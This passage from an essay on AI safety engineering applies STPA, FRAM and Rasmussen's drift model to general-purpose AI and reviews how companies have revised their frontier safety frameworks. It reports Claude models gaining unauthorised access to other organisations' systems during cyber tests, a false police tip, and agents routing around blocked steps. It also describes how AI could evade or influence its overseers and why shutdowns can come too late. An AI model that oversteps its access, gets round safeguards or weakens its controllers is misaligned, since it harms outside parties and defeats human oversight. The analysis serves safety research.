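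The reply works less well for cyberattacks because there are no physical materials to control. OpenAI had cybersecurity on its list, and the intrusion at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing for that capability. The list covered the right step, but the people running the test did not guard it well enough. The reply also does not help with gradual disempowerment or with 3,000 hospitals that misread the same drug code, since neither includes a step that is hard for the AI.

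### Broad entries

Developers could also write broader entries, such as "can act on its own for long periods" or "can automate AI research." These do not name any particular route to disaster, so they might stand in for general capability. Lawmakers already do something similar when they use training compute to decide which models their rules cover.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has one very broad category, "sabotage risk", which covers whether the company's models might act autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes deliberate misuse by people. Read literally, the category could include hospital agents that order the wrong drug. But a team looking for "sabotage" will probably spend its time on hidden goals and deception rather than on whether somebody has updated the drug codes.

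Broad entries are also harder to test, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated AI research. A tester would have no test to run for an entry as broad as "can contribute to a catastrophe".

A developer could instead use the specific tests as a measure of general capability. If models that are good at biology and hacking tend to be good at most other things, a high score would be a warning sign of abilities nobody has tested. This is sensible, but the measure is not very accurate. CSIS points out that models do not become dangerous evenly across fields, partly because training improves skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

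Broad entries therefore seem most useful for deciding when to look harder for routes to harm. A company that finds its model can work alone for a week has good reason to do so, but the entry doesn't specify which routes to examine.

### Are the missed risks milder?

Developers choose the items on their lists for their severity, so one might expect the risks they leave out to be mostly less severe. Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern. The false tip and the other website cases did little harm, and the company considered them much less severe than four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Those four all happened during tests of cybersecurity, a capability developers widely track.

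Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for worse incidents. The first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is reassuring about what single agents did in Anthropic's own tests and training, but the comparison is uneven. In the four incidents, the evaluators had given the models a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. It is not surprising that these models did more damage than one that was filling in forms.

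A scan like this would also miss some of the risks that matter most here. If agents at 3,000 hospitals each cause one death, each transcript contains a single ordinary-looking prescription. Gradual disempowerment would produce millions of transcripts in which the AI did exactly what people asked. Studying wages, ownership and who makes decisions would be a better way to detect it.

So the reply is probably right about sudden harm from a single agent, but it is much less convincing about harm that is slow or that becomes serious only when many small cases add up.

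### Interaction and breadth

The claim that risk comes from interactions between parts is independent of the claim that it comes from the breadth of a single part, meaning how many different things it can do. People who compare capability lists with FMEA often conflate the two. The Mars lander's leg sensor and software could each do very little, but together they probably destroyed the spacecraft. A very versatile AI on a computer with no connections and no users would interact with nothing and do no harm.

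The record of safety engineering directly supports the claim about interactions. It does much less for the claim about breadth, because the machines in those accidents were nearly all narrow. The AI cases are also mostly about interactions:

| Case | Did the harm depend on interaction? | Did it depend on one system's breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Yes, between sensor and software | No |
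| Cheating in Vaid's teams | Largely, through shared work | No, the agents only wrote programs |
| False tip to the police | Yes, with a website the testers had not chosen | Partly, since the model could respond to almost any page |
| Claude getting around access limits | Yes, with outside websites and servers | Probably, since the models found other routes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, across the economy and government | Not strictly, since many narrow systems might do the same |

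To support the claim about breadth, someone would have to show that one broad system is more dangerous than a set of narrow tools with the same abilities and access. This could be true in at least two ways.

A broad system may find another route when one is blocked. A narrow tool that can't fetch a web page returns an error, whereas Claude used a link-shortening service. Such workarounds are useful for getting past a broken link, but they become dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard. They also weaken the reply based on necessary steps, because guarding a step helps less if the system can find a substitute for it.

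A broad system may also replace several people who could each have objected. An ordinary company has one employee approve an invoice and another pay it, so a fraudulent payment needs two dishonest people or one very careless one. An agent that does both jobs removes that check, although neither job requires a dangerous capability. CSIS's questions for evaluators include how many hands AI "removes from the workflow". The company could keep the check by using two agents, but if they are copies of one model, they may make the same mistake.

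Both mechanisms are plausible, but none of the evidence above isolates them. Vaid changed what the agents could see and kept their task the same. To test breadth, researchers could instead give one group of agents a full set of abilities and divide the same abilities among specialised agents in another group, keeping access and the goal the same. They could then block the obvious route and count how often each group reached a forbidden result by another route. If both groups did so equally often, the danger would come from the abilities and how they interact. If the broad agents did so much more often, that would support the argument from generality, which currently lacks such evidence.

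Nobody can list everything that a human component of a system, such as a pilot or plant operator, could do. Safety engineers instead limit what one person can reach, require a second person for some actions and train people to report problems. Their long experience with these controls is encouraging, but it comes from people who work at human speed and usually make different mistakes from their colleagues, whereas thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day.

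## Systems-theoretic analysis applied to general-purpose AI

Researchers have applied STPA and related methods to several AI systems and found problems that no test of the model alone would reveal, in the people, software and organisations around it. Most of these systems had a specific task, but the methods are harder to apply when the AI can attempt almost any task and can influence the people who are supposed to control it.

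### The case for looking beyond the model

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, was an early advocate of this approach. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and applies each to AI. One lesson is to treat the people and institutions that use a model as part of the system, along with the model itself. Suppose a police force uses a model to predict crime. Its predictions may be fair by some statistical measure, but officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. If the developers then retrain the model on those arrests, they reintroduce the bias, which changing the model alone would not prevent.

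Dobbe also describes a scandal in the Netherlands, where the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on algorithmic risk scores. Many of the families fell into debt and lost their homes or cars. In STPA's terms, the government's process model left out the effects of a false accusation on a family.

Dobbe worries more about general-purpose models because of what Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit what an engineer can add to a machine, but software has no such limit, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. He objects that it lists risks without discussing how complete the list is or how the experts chose the risks.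 He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

That conclusion is stronger than Dobbe's argument supports. If safety depends on context, nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe everywhere, but a hospital might still use one safely for a particular job. Dobbe himself points out that aviation copes with unreliable weather predictions because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He advises, more modestly, that a simpler model may often be the better choice for safety-critical work. He also warned in 2022 that it would be naive to expect Leveson's methods to transfer easily to AI, whose flexibility makes it hard to draw a good control structure.

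### Three systems with definite jobs

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three boundaries covering different parts of its development and use, producing nine control diagrams in total.

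A hospital that hasn't decided whether doctors may ignore the sepsis alert will discover this when somebody tries to draw the diagram, because the doctors' position in it depends on the answer. Doctors who are free to ignore the alert belong above the warning system, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system is in effect controlling them.

The case studies had a common problem of missing feedback between teams. For example, the people who train a model often use a dataset that another group collected, and the two groups may have no way to tell each other about problems. Rismani and colleagues also found it awkward to draw a boundary around the model alone. Developers choose its structure and training data, but they do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it.

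This experience led to PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. It helps analysts study the whole system, include harms such as loss of privacy, trace each harm to somebody who could prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes.

The case studies are good evidence that people can carry out STPA on AI systems, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives, since nobody analysed the same three systems with another method. None of the three was an agent, and the image generators could produce almost any picture but no other kind of output.

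*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and evaluations.

### Sorting the ways people could lose control

Barrett and colleagues used STPA's control loop to organise the many worries that people describe as "loss of control". They considered the simplest useful case, in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, and worked through each part of the loop. Some of their entries are:

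| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| How the controller chooses commands | Staff know they should switch the AI off, but their organisation depends on it too heavily |
| | Staff relax a precaution because nothing has gone wrong yet |
| The controller's process model | Staff misjudge the AI's goals or abilities |
| | Conditions change after testing and nobody notices |
| The controlled process, including the AI | The AI has different goals and carries out only the commands that suit them |
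| Commands and feedback | Commands or reports arrive late, incomplete or wrong |

Many of these worries were already familiar, so the table is mainly useful for prompting analysts who might otherwise think of only one or two. For instance, staff may underestimate an AI and give it safeguards meant for a weaker one, which capability tests are supposed to prevent. The table also includes the opposite mistake, in which staff overestimate the AI and give it a job it can't do. A list of dangerous capabilities gives no one a reason to check for that.

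The table also covers an AI that disobeys because it understands the situation better than its controller and sees that the command is dangerous, much as a pilot might rightly refuse an instruction from air traffic control. Staff would find it hard to tell this AI from one that disobeys for reasons of its own.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency's AI agent looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to use. They left out systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies itself, people who deliberately undermine control, and the managers and regulators above the controller. These omissions include much of what makes general-purpose AI difficult. They also call it an open question whether the approach would work for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

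### An AI company as the system

Carlucci and colleagues analysed the company that develops the AI, so their analysis includes some of those managers. In their scenario, a developer's engineers use AI agents to write and change the company's own code. The danger is that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers reconstructed a generic company from public documents. They assumed it already had sensible protections, including human review of code, restrictions on what agents can run, and a way for staff to report problems. They then applied three methods.

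**Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA)** is meant for systems that so far exist mainly as a description of how people intend to run them. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from companies' safety frameworks and reports and from existing laws. They recorded the gaps in it, then compared its requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts.

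The first pass found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents cover technical controls in much more detail than who is responsible for them. Four duties have no named owner: keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. For several controls that enforce rules, the documents also don't specify who writes the rules.

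The documents also name an officer who can widen a model's use inside the company by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but they name nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. Somebody at a real company may well have that authority, and Carlucci and colleagues say only that outsiders can't confirm it. That still matters if regulators are relying on the published frameworks.

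STPA showed how a correct decision can come too late. The control structure had a safety and security team at the top, followed by engineers, the AI agent, and the code. The team can order an agent to stop, but it might do so only after the agent has done damage, because the company's approval procedure is slow or a warning has been waiting in a queue.

Suppose a warning waits 20 minutes, somebody takes 10 minutes to examine it, and a manager takes another 30 to approve the shutdown. If the agent makes a change every two minutes, it makes 30 more changes before it stops. This can happen even if everyone follows the procedure and the stop command works. A faster agent makes the same procedure more dangerous, so a company that upgrades its agent should recheck how quickly its staff can act.

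**The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM)**, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, looks for harm that comes from ordinary variation in people's work. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and ask what happens if several of them are at the lenient end of acceptable at once. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

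- Several controls weaken together, because staff grant exceptions and the volume of code grows faster than the time available to review it.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its controls still suit the old one.
- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard by which people and tests judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code for themselves.

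Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters if controls weaken together. If three independent checks each miss one bad change in ten, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If each check slips to missing two in ten, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which is eight times as many. Each team sees its own check get a little worse, and nobody sees the eightfold increase unless somebody looks at all three together. In practice the checks probably also tend to miss the same things, so the true figures would be higher.

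None of these findings is about what the model can do, so capability tests would not have produced them. But an experienced auditor using none of the three methods might also have noticed that nobody was in charge of pausing a model. Carlucci and colleagues did not compare the methods with such an auditor.

The paper lists other limits. Its analysis is based on public documents, so it doesn't show whether any of these problems occurs at a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, which may differ a great deal from how a company describes it. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls and that technology behaves consistently, though the analysis had to drop the second assumption for AI agents.

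They deliberately did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often these occur or how much harm they do. A company with a small safety team would therefore have to work out which gaps to close first.

Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. AI tools for hazard analysis can also create hazards themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and identifies dangers such as a report released with unresolved errors, or a system description deliberately altered to influence the results.

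### What a general-purpose agent leaves open

To complete an STPA, analysts have to specify where the system ends, what it is for and which commands its controllers can give. These were fairly clear for the insulin program and the coding agents, but they are much less clear for an agent that people can ask to do almost anything.

The system's boundary may depend on what the agent does next. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip during a test, the Philadelphia police became part of the system, although nobody running the test had chosen to involve them.

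Analysts can't tell which of a system's actions are unsafe unless they know its purpose. For example, an agent should delete thousands of files if a user has asked it to clear out old backups, but the same action would be disastrous if the user only wanted a folder tidied.

The commands are also hard to list. Thomas's train door controller had four commands and four yes-or-no conditions, which gave 128 cases. Suppose an agent has 50 tools and only 20 yes-or-no conditions matter. The number of cases is

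50 × 2 × 2²⁰ = 104,857,600.

Analysts could merge most of these, as Thomas did with the doors, but they would first have to know which 20 conditions mattered. If one of the tools lets the agent write and run its own programs, that single entry covers a practically unlimited range of actions.

Analysts can reduce this problem by treating the agent as the controlled process, as Barrett and colleagues did. The people who run an agent have only a few commands, such as starting it, changing its permissions, updating it and stopping it, so the commands are easy to list. But whether it is unsafe to let the agent continue depends on what it is doing and where, and those contexts are still hard to list.

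Developers can also make the agent less general. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes "task-specific agents". Analysts would use STPA to find an agent's hazards, and developers would then enforce limits on where information can go. A hospital's agent might be allowed to read a patient's record but not email it to anyone outside the hospital. Analysts would again have a defined purpose for the agent and a manageable list of its actions to work from. Narrowing the agent is probably the best option where it is available, but it gives up some of the generality that makes these agents attractive.

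### When the agent can influence its controllers

In a 2026 essay that shares the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, Oliver Sourbut argues that AI differs from most technology because an AI agent can in principle "act back" on every level of the structure meant to control it. Sourbut works at the Future of Life Foundation and previously modelled loss-of-control risks for the UK government. An agent could deceive its users, help somebody lobby a regulator, or spread propaganda that makes it harder for the public to decide what the rules should be. Success in one of these could make the next easier.

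This makes the problem partly one of security, because an agent with the wrong goals, or a person using one, might look for the weakest point in the controls, unlike a physical hazard such as wet rails in a train system.

An AI can also weaken its controllers without trying to. Sourbut gives the example of a company that has fewer potential whistleblowers because it automates its research. In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, a coding agent gradually changes the standard for judging its work simply by doing more of the work.

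An analyst can show an AI's influence on a person in an STPA diagram by drawing the AI as that person's controller, as Rismani and colleagues did for doctors who must obey an alert. Knowing which influences to draw is harder. An agent that can write to anybody might influence a manager, an inspector or a voter, and a diagram with arrows from the agent to everyone would not help anyone decide what to fix.

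Sourbut recommends that analysts "think up the chain", from the agent to the company, the regulator, the courts and the public. If one level fails, a higher one may still correct the failure. He also thinks AI could strengthen some of these levels, for instance by helping regulators to foresee problems. But he acknowledges that the higher levels are slow. A regulator can take years to write a standard, so it is poorly placed to compensate when a safety team acts too late.

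### Rasmussen's three strategies

Jens Rasmussen, whose work Leveson built on, thought that different hazards call for different methods, and *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three strategies. For frequent small accidents, such as injuries at work, managers can rely on statistics. For larger, less frequent ones, such as hotel fires and train collisions, engineers can study the latest accident and improve the design. Some accidents, such as a major release from a nuclear plant, are so severe that society can't wait for one to learn from, so analysts have to predict how they could happen. Rasmussen reserved this third strategy for well-defined hazards in tightly coupled systems, where analysts can work out how one event would lead to the next.

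General-purpose AI does not fit this scheme well. Its worst outcomes would be too harmful to learn about by experience, which is the reason to use prediction. But Rasmussen's conditions for prediction are unlikely to hold, because the hazards are poorly defined and an economy full of AI agents is not much like a reactor.

Some parts of the problem suit this kind of analysis better. A company's process for reviewing and releasing AI-written code has known steps in a known order, so analysts can reasonably try to predict how it might go wrong. For smaller and more common harms, such as agents that misuse websites, developers can count and investigate incidents, so they need to predict much less. Rasmussen also held that analysts must study how a hazard is controlled in a particular system or type of system, because they can't study it for all systems at once. This favours separate analyses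 of hospitals, banks and AI companies over a single analysis of "general-purpose AI".

### Can the method adapt?

Chatzimichailidou (2024) offers one defense of systems-theoretic analysis in a presentation on AI safety, arguing that the principles of communication and control stay the same and only the complexity changes. This is plausible for an AI whose mistakes are unintentional, but an AI that might choose its actions based on how people are trying to control it differs in more than complexity.

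One way to deal with complexity is to repeat the analysis. Rismani and colleagues designed PHASE to be repeated, so that analysts can add a hazard or redraw a diagram when the AI or its users change. This works as long as analysts can finish each update before the next change. If a thorough analysis takes three months and the company adopts a new model every two, the company will always be relying on an analysis of an old model.

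Barrett and colleagues offer an analogy with a chief executive, who controls an organisation of thousands of people that is far more capable than any one of them. As with pilots and plant operators, limits such as budgets and audits can work without a list of everything people might do. But employees have different interests and often report each other's misconduct, while thousands of copies of one AI model might not. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may also differ from people in speed and in how widely it could deceive.

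They also note that STPA applies to security as well as to accidents. The security version, STPA-SEC, is the obvious response to Sourbut's argument. But the defenders in the drone exercise used a version of STPA-SEC and still missed about half of the planned attacks. Their opponents were people using much the same method.

Finally, a failed analysis can be informative. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if analysts can't find any arrangement in which somebody could stop an agent in time, the designers may learn that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This may be the most useful result, provided that somebody has the authority to act on it. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the public documents leave that kind of authority unclear.

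### What comes into view and what stays hidden

The methods do best with risks that come from how people organise their control of an AI. They do much less for risks that depend on an agent finding a route nobody has imagined:

| Risk | Capability list | Systems-theoretic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has clear authority to narrow an AI's use | Not covered | Covered |
| The command to stop an agent comes too late | Not covered | Covered |
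| Several safeguards weaken together | Not covered | Covered, but only company data can confirm it |
| A model can help a novice make a biological weapon | Covered, with direct tests | Can show that somebody should test for it |
| An agent does harm in a setting nobody considered | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| Small harms add up across many organisations | Mostly missed | Missed if the analysis stops at one organisation |

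The first three rows are a real advantage, and a developer could act on them without waiting for better theory. For example, it could name the person who may restrict a model and time how long a shutdown takes. The last row depends on who does the analysis. A team that studies one AI company or one hospital is unlikely to discover that 3,000 hospitals are misreading the same drug code, but a health regulator could if it drew the system boundary around all of them.

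## Migration toward the boundary of safe operation, and why fixed lists go stale

If a health regulator analysed all 3,000 hospitals, its analysis would be accurate only for a while. Pharmacists who had checked a thousand of the agent's orders without finding a mistake might start checking one in five, and the developer might replace the model. The pharmacists' change would be an example of what Rasmussen called migration toward the boundary. He argued that when people are under pressure to save money and effort, everyday practice tends to move toward the limit of what is safe, although nobody decides to take a risk.

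### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Each way of running a ferry company can be pictured as a point on a map, and the usable part of the map lies inside three boundaries. The company goes out of business if it crosses the boundary of economic failure, and its crews cannot keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, the work itself goes wrong, and a ship may sink.

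Rasmussen's explanation of the migration has five steps:

1. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people have some freedom in how they do it. They hardly ever follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by working to rule.
2. As conditions change from day to day, people try small variations. Rasmussen compares these to the random movements of molecules in a gas.
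3. Managers favour the variations that save money, and staff favour the ones that save effort. These pressures push the company away from economic failure and unacceptable workload, and so toward the boundary of acceptable performance.
4. Safety campaigns push back. They work only while they last, because the pressures of cost and effort never stop.
5. If the company crosses the boundary at a point where it can't turn back, it has an accident.

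### Zeebrugge and layered defences

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions made in many separate places. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies sent overweight loads, and the people in charge of passengers let too many aboard, all of which affected the ship's stability. Managers pressed for quick departures, and they had moved the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked. Most of these people were trying to do their own jobs cheaply, and none could see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's safety.

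Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so that one mistake does no harm. Rasmussen points out that this also hides the migration, because somebody who neglects one layer sees no effect. Suppose a ferry makes 1,000 sailings a year and has three independent protections, each of which fails once in 100 sailings. All three fail together about once in a million sailings, or once in 1,000 years. If the crew stops bothering with one of them, an accident becomes likely once in 10,000 sailings, or once in ten years. The ship is 100 times more dangerous, but the chance of five years without an accident is still

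0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The crew would probably conclude that the protection had been a waste of time. Rasmussen thought that in a company that has drifted this far, preventing one mistake would only delay the accident until another set it off.

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, added a safety margin to the map. This is a limit that an organisation sets for itself inside the accident boundary. Organisations tend to pull the margin in after a publicised accident and let it creep out during quiet periods, since people who overstep it usually come to no harm. In their example, staff at a full hospital had become used to starting operations before an intensive-care bed was free. One day no bed came free, and they had to cancel an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic.

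Researchers have since used this account to build a computer simulation of an organisation under pressure to perform better. In various scenarios, the simulated organisation let its standard of acceptable performance slip and ended up at very high risk of disaster, much as Rasmussen had described. This is a useful check that the theory is consistent, but it is weak evidence that real organisations behave this way, since the modellers built Rasmussen's pressures into the simulation.

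### An airliner's tail

A better-documented case comes from Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, who calls the process "drift into failure". In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism in its tail broke. A nut moved up and down a long screw to tilt the tailplane, and without enough grease the thread of the nut wore away. The required interval between greasings had grown for decades:

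| Date | Reason for the interval | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | The manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | Greasing at every second "B check", a routine inspection | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks become less frequent | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Greasing now belongs to "A checks", which become less frequent | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks become less frequent again | 1,600 |
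| 1996 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators shaped these lubrication schedules, and each schedule differed only modestly from the one before. Dekker explains that such changes are tempting because an airline can measure what it saves by greasing less often but can't easily measure how much safety it has given up. Every safe landing also seems to confirm the decision.

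Dekker emphasises that nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals. But he reports that the recovered screw showed no sign of having been adequately greased at its last scheduled greasing, so ordinary bad maintenance probably also contributed.

The case shows that a list can fail even when it includes the right failure mode. An FMEA row for the worn nut, written in 1965, would still have identified the failure mode correctly in 2000, but its occurrence score would have been far too low because it depended on a greasing schedule that the airline no longer followed.

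### Three ways a list goes out of date

Suppose a sign on a bridge sets a weight limit of 20 tonnes. Drivers may get into the habit of ignoring it, rust may weaken the bridge, or the council may repaint the sign to say 30 tonnes because hauliers threaten to use another town's bridge. In each case the sign no longer keeps people safe, but the remedy is different.

A list of dangerous AI capabilities can similarly go out of date. The way people work with a model can drift from the assumptions behind the list. The models can change, so that what was safe last year no longer is. A company can also loosen the list or its thresholds, perhaps because of competition. Rasmussen's 1997 model describes only the drift in how people work.

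### Drift in practice

There is little direct evidence of drift inside AI companies. Some of the best comes from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months.

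This looks a little like the greasing schedule, since a company missed a deadline and then extended it. But Anthropic published the lapse and gave a sensible reason for the change, that the short interval encouraged rushed, poorer tests. Fewer good evaluations might well be more useful than twice as many bad ones. If the interval grew again each time it became inconvenient, the comparison with the airliner would be much stronger.

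Carlucci and colleagues described a plausible drift, in which a company grants more exceptions while its reviewers have less time, but they based their account on public documents. Nobody has published a study that followed an AI company's staff over several years to see whether their precautions weakened.

Incident reports might not reveal this migration either. Dekker notes that before 1985 a mechanic could have reported a missed 2,500-hour wear check on the tail mechanism as an incident, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed a far longer interval. Mechanics also had to grease the part at night, from the basket of a lift truck, through openings barely big enough for a hand. None of them reported this, because they always did the job that way.

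### Models that outrun the list

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. By February 2026, Anthropic noted, they could browse the web, run code and use computers, and each new ability had brought new risks. A hospital that approved an AI for answering questions in 2023 would have to reassess the product once it could order drugs, even if the staff were as careful as before.

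The pace of change may be increasing. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect the rate of progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation and not just extra staff or computing power. Anthropic based the announcement partly on what it expected from future models, so the announcement does not show that the rate of progress has already doubled.

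If the pace of progress doubles, a company that reviews its list every six months will go about a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, between reviews. This would not mean the list lacked an important entry, but it would shorten the time anyone could safely assume the list was still adequate.

In biology, for example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick knowledge tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

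Rasmussen knew that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than the law, but in his diagram only practice moves toward the boundary of safe operation. With AI, the boundary can move too, so a company can end up on the wrong side of it without changing its practice.

### Lists that companies loosen

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, with persuasion and model autonomy among its tracked risks. All three of the largest developers have since revised their frameworks, and most have both added and removed things:

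| Date | Framework | Added or tightened | Dropped, loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The ability to copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; evaluations every six months instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | An approach to models that deceive people | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
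| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Research Categories for less understood risks | Persuasion; OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
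| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | The promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside reviews | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | At least 200 staff must see the full report, instead of all with regular clearance |

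Some changes are hard to classify, such as Google DeepMind's decision in April 2026 to merge misalignment with machine-learning research.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest example of a company loosening a commitment because of competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Nine months later, the company turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

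Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards it could need later. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

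Anthropic's current commitments depend on what its rivals do. It promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. It makes no such promise for the case where a close rival is careless, although that case worried it enough to rewrite the policy. In other circumstances, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

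A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and objected that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. This loss of trust matters even if the new policy is wiser, because outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's next threshold if the company can revise the current one under pressure.

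A company that loosens its list moves the official limit openly, whereas in the migration Rasmussen described in 1997 it would drift toward that limit. Loosening is closer to the creeping margin that he and Cook described later, but that margin moves outward because nothing has gone wrong, and Anthropic mainly cited competition and feasibility as its reasons. Rasmussen also thought competition could weaken the bodies that set limits. In his analysis of tanker and ferry accidents, he describes how a depressed shipping market in the 1980s neutralised insurers and national authorities, and how shipowners influenced the societies that certify ships.

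### Which revisions are learning?

A defender of lists can reply that people are supposed to update them, and that a company that never changed its list would be more worrying. Two of Anthropic's revisions support this, because both look like the result of learning. Anthropic set its original threshold for self-copying while it was still working out what the threats were, and later concluded that reaching that threshold did not call for stronger safeguards. In April 2026 it reworded its threshold for automated AI research because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean that researchers were twice as productive, which is easier to reach.

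Others are harder to judge. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the same threshold would not apply if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture self-reinforcing progress. That is reasonable, but it also means a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without reaching the threshold.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied the relevant safeguards. Anthropic argued that the threat to biosecurity came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model hardly affected it. This may well be correct, but when a company narrows a standard just as it has to meet it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or wants a standard that is easier to meet.

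OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation within five months of each other, so evidence about the danger probably did not determine both decisions.

One way to judge a revision is to check whether the company cites new evidence about the danger or only new difficulties in dealing with it. By that standard, the change to the self-copying threshold mostly reflected learning, while the end of the unconditional pause mostly did not. This test is only a rough guide, since a company can find evidence for a change it wanted to make anyway.

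Frequent revision helps only if somebody notices what needs revising. Anthropic published nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026, but most of the recent versions reworded existing thresholds or changed procedures.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

An investigator who looks for drift after an accident will usually find some, because almost every organisation has cut a cost or relaxed a rule at some point. Rasmussen saw drift behind Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Dekker himself observes that faults are easy to see "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet". But he does not compare Alaska Airlines with airlines that also extended their greasing intervals and had no crash, so it's hard to know how dangerous the longer intervals were.

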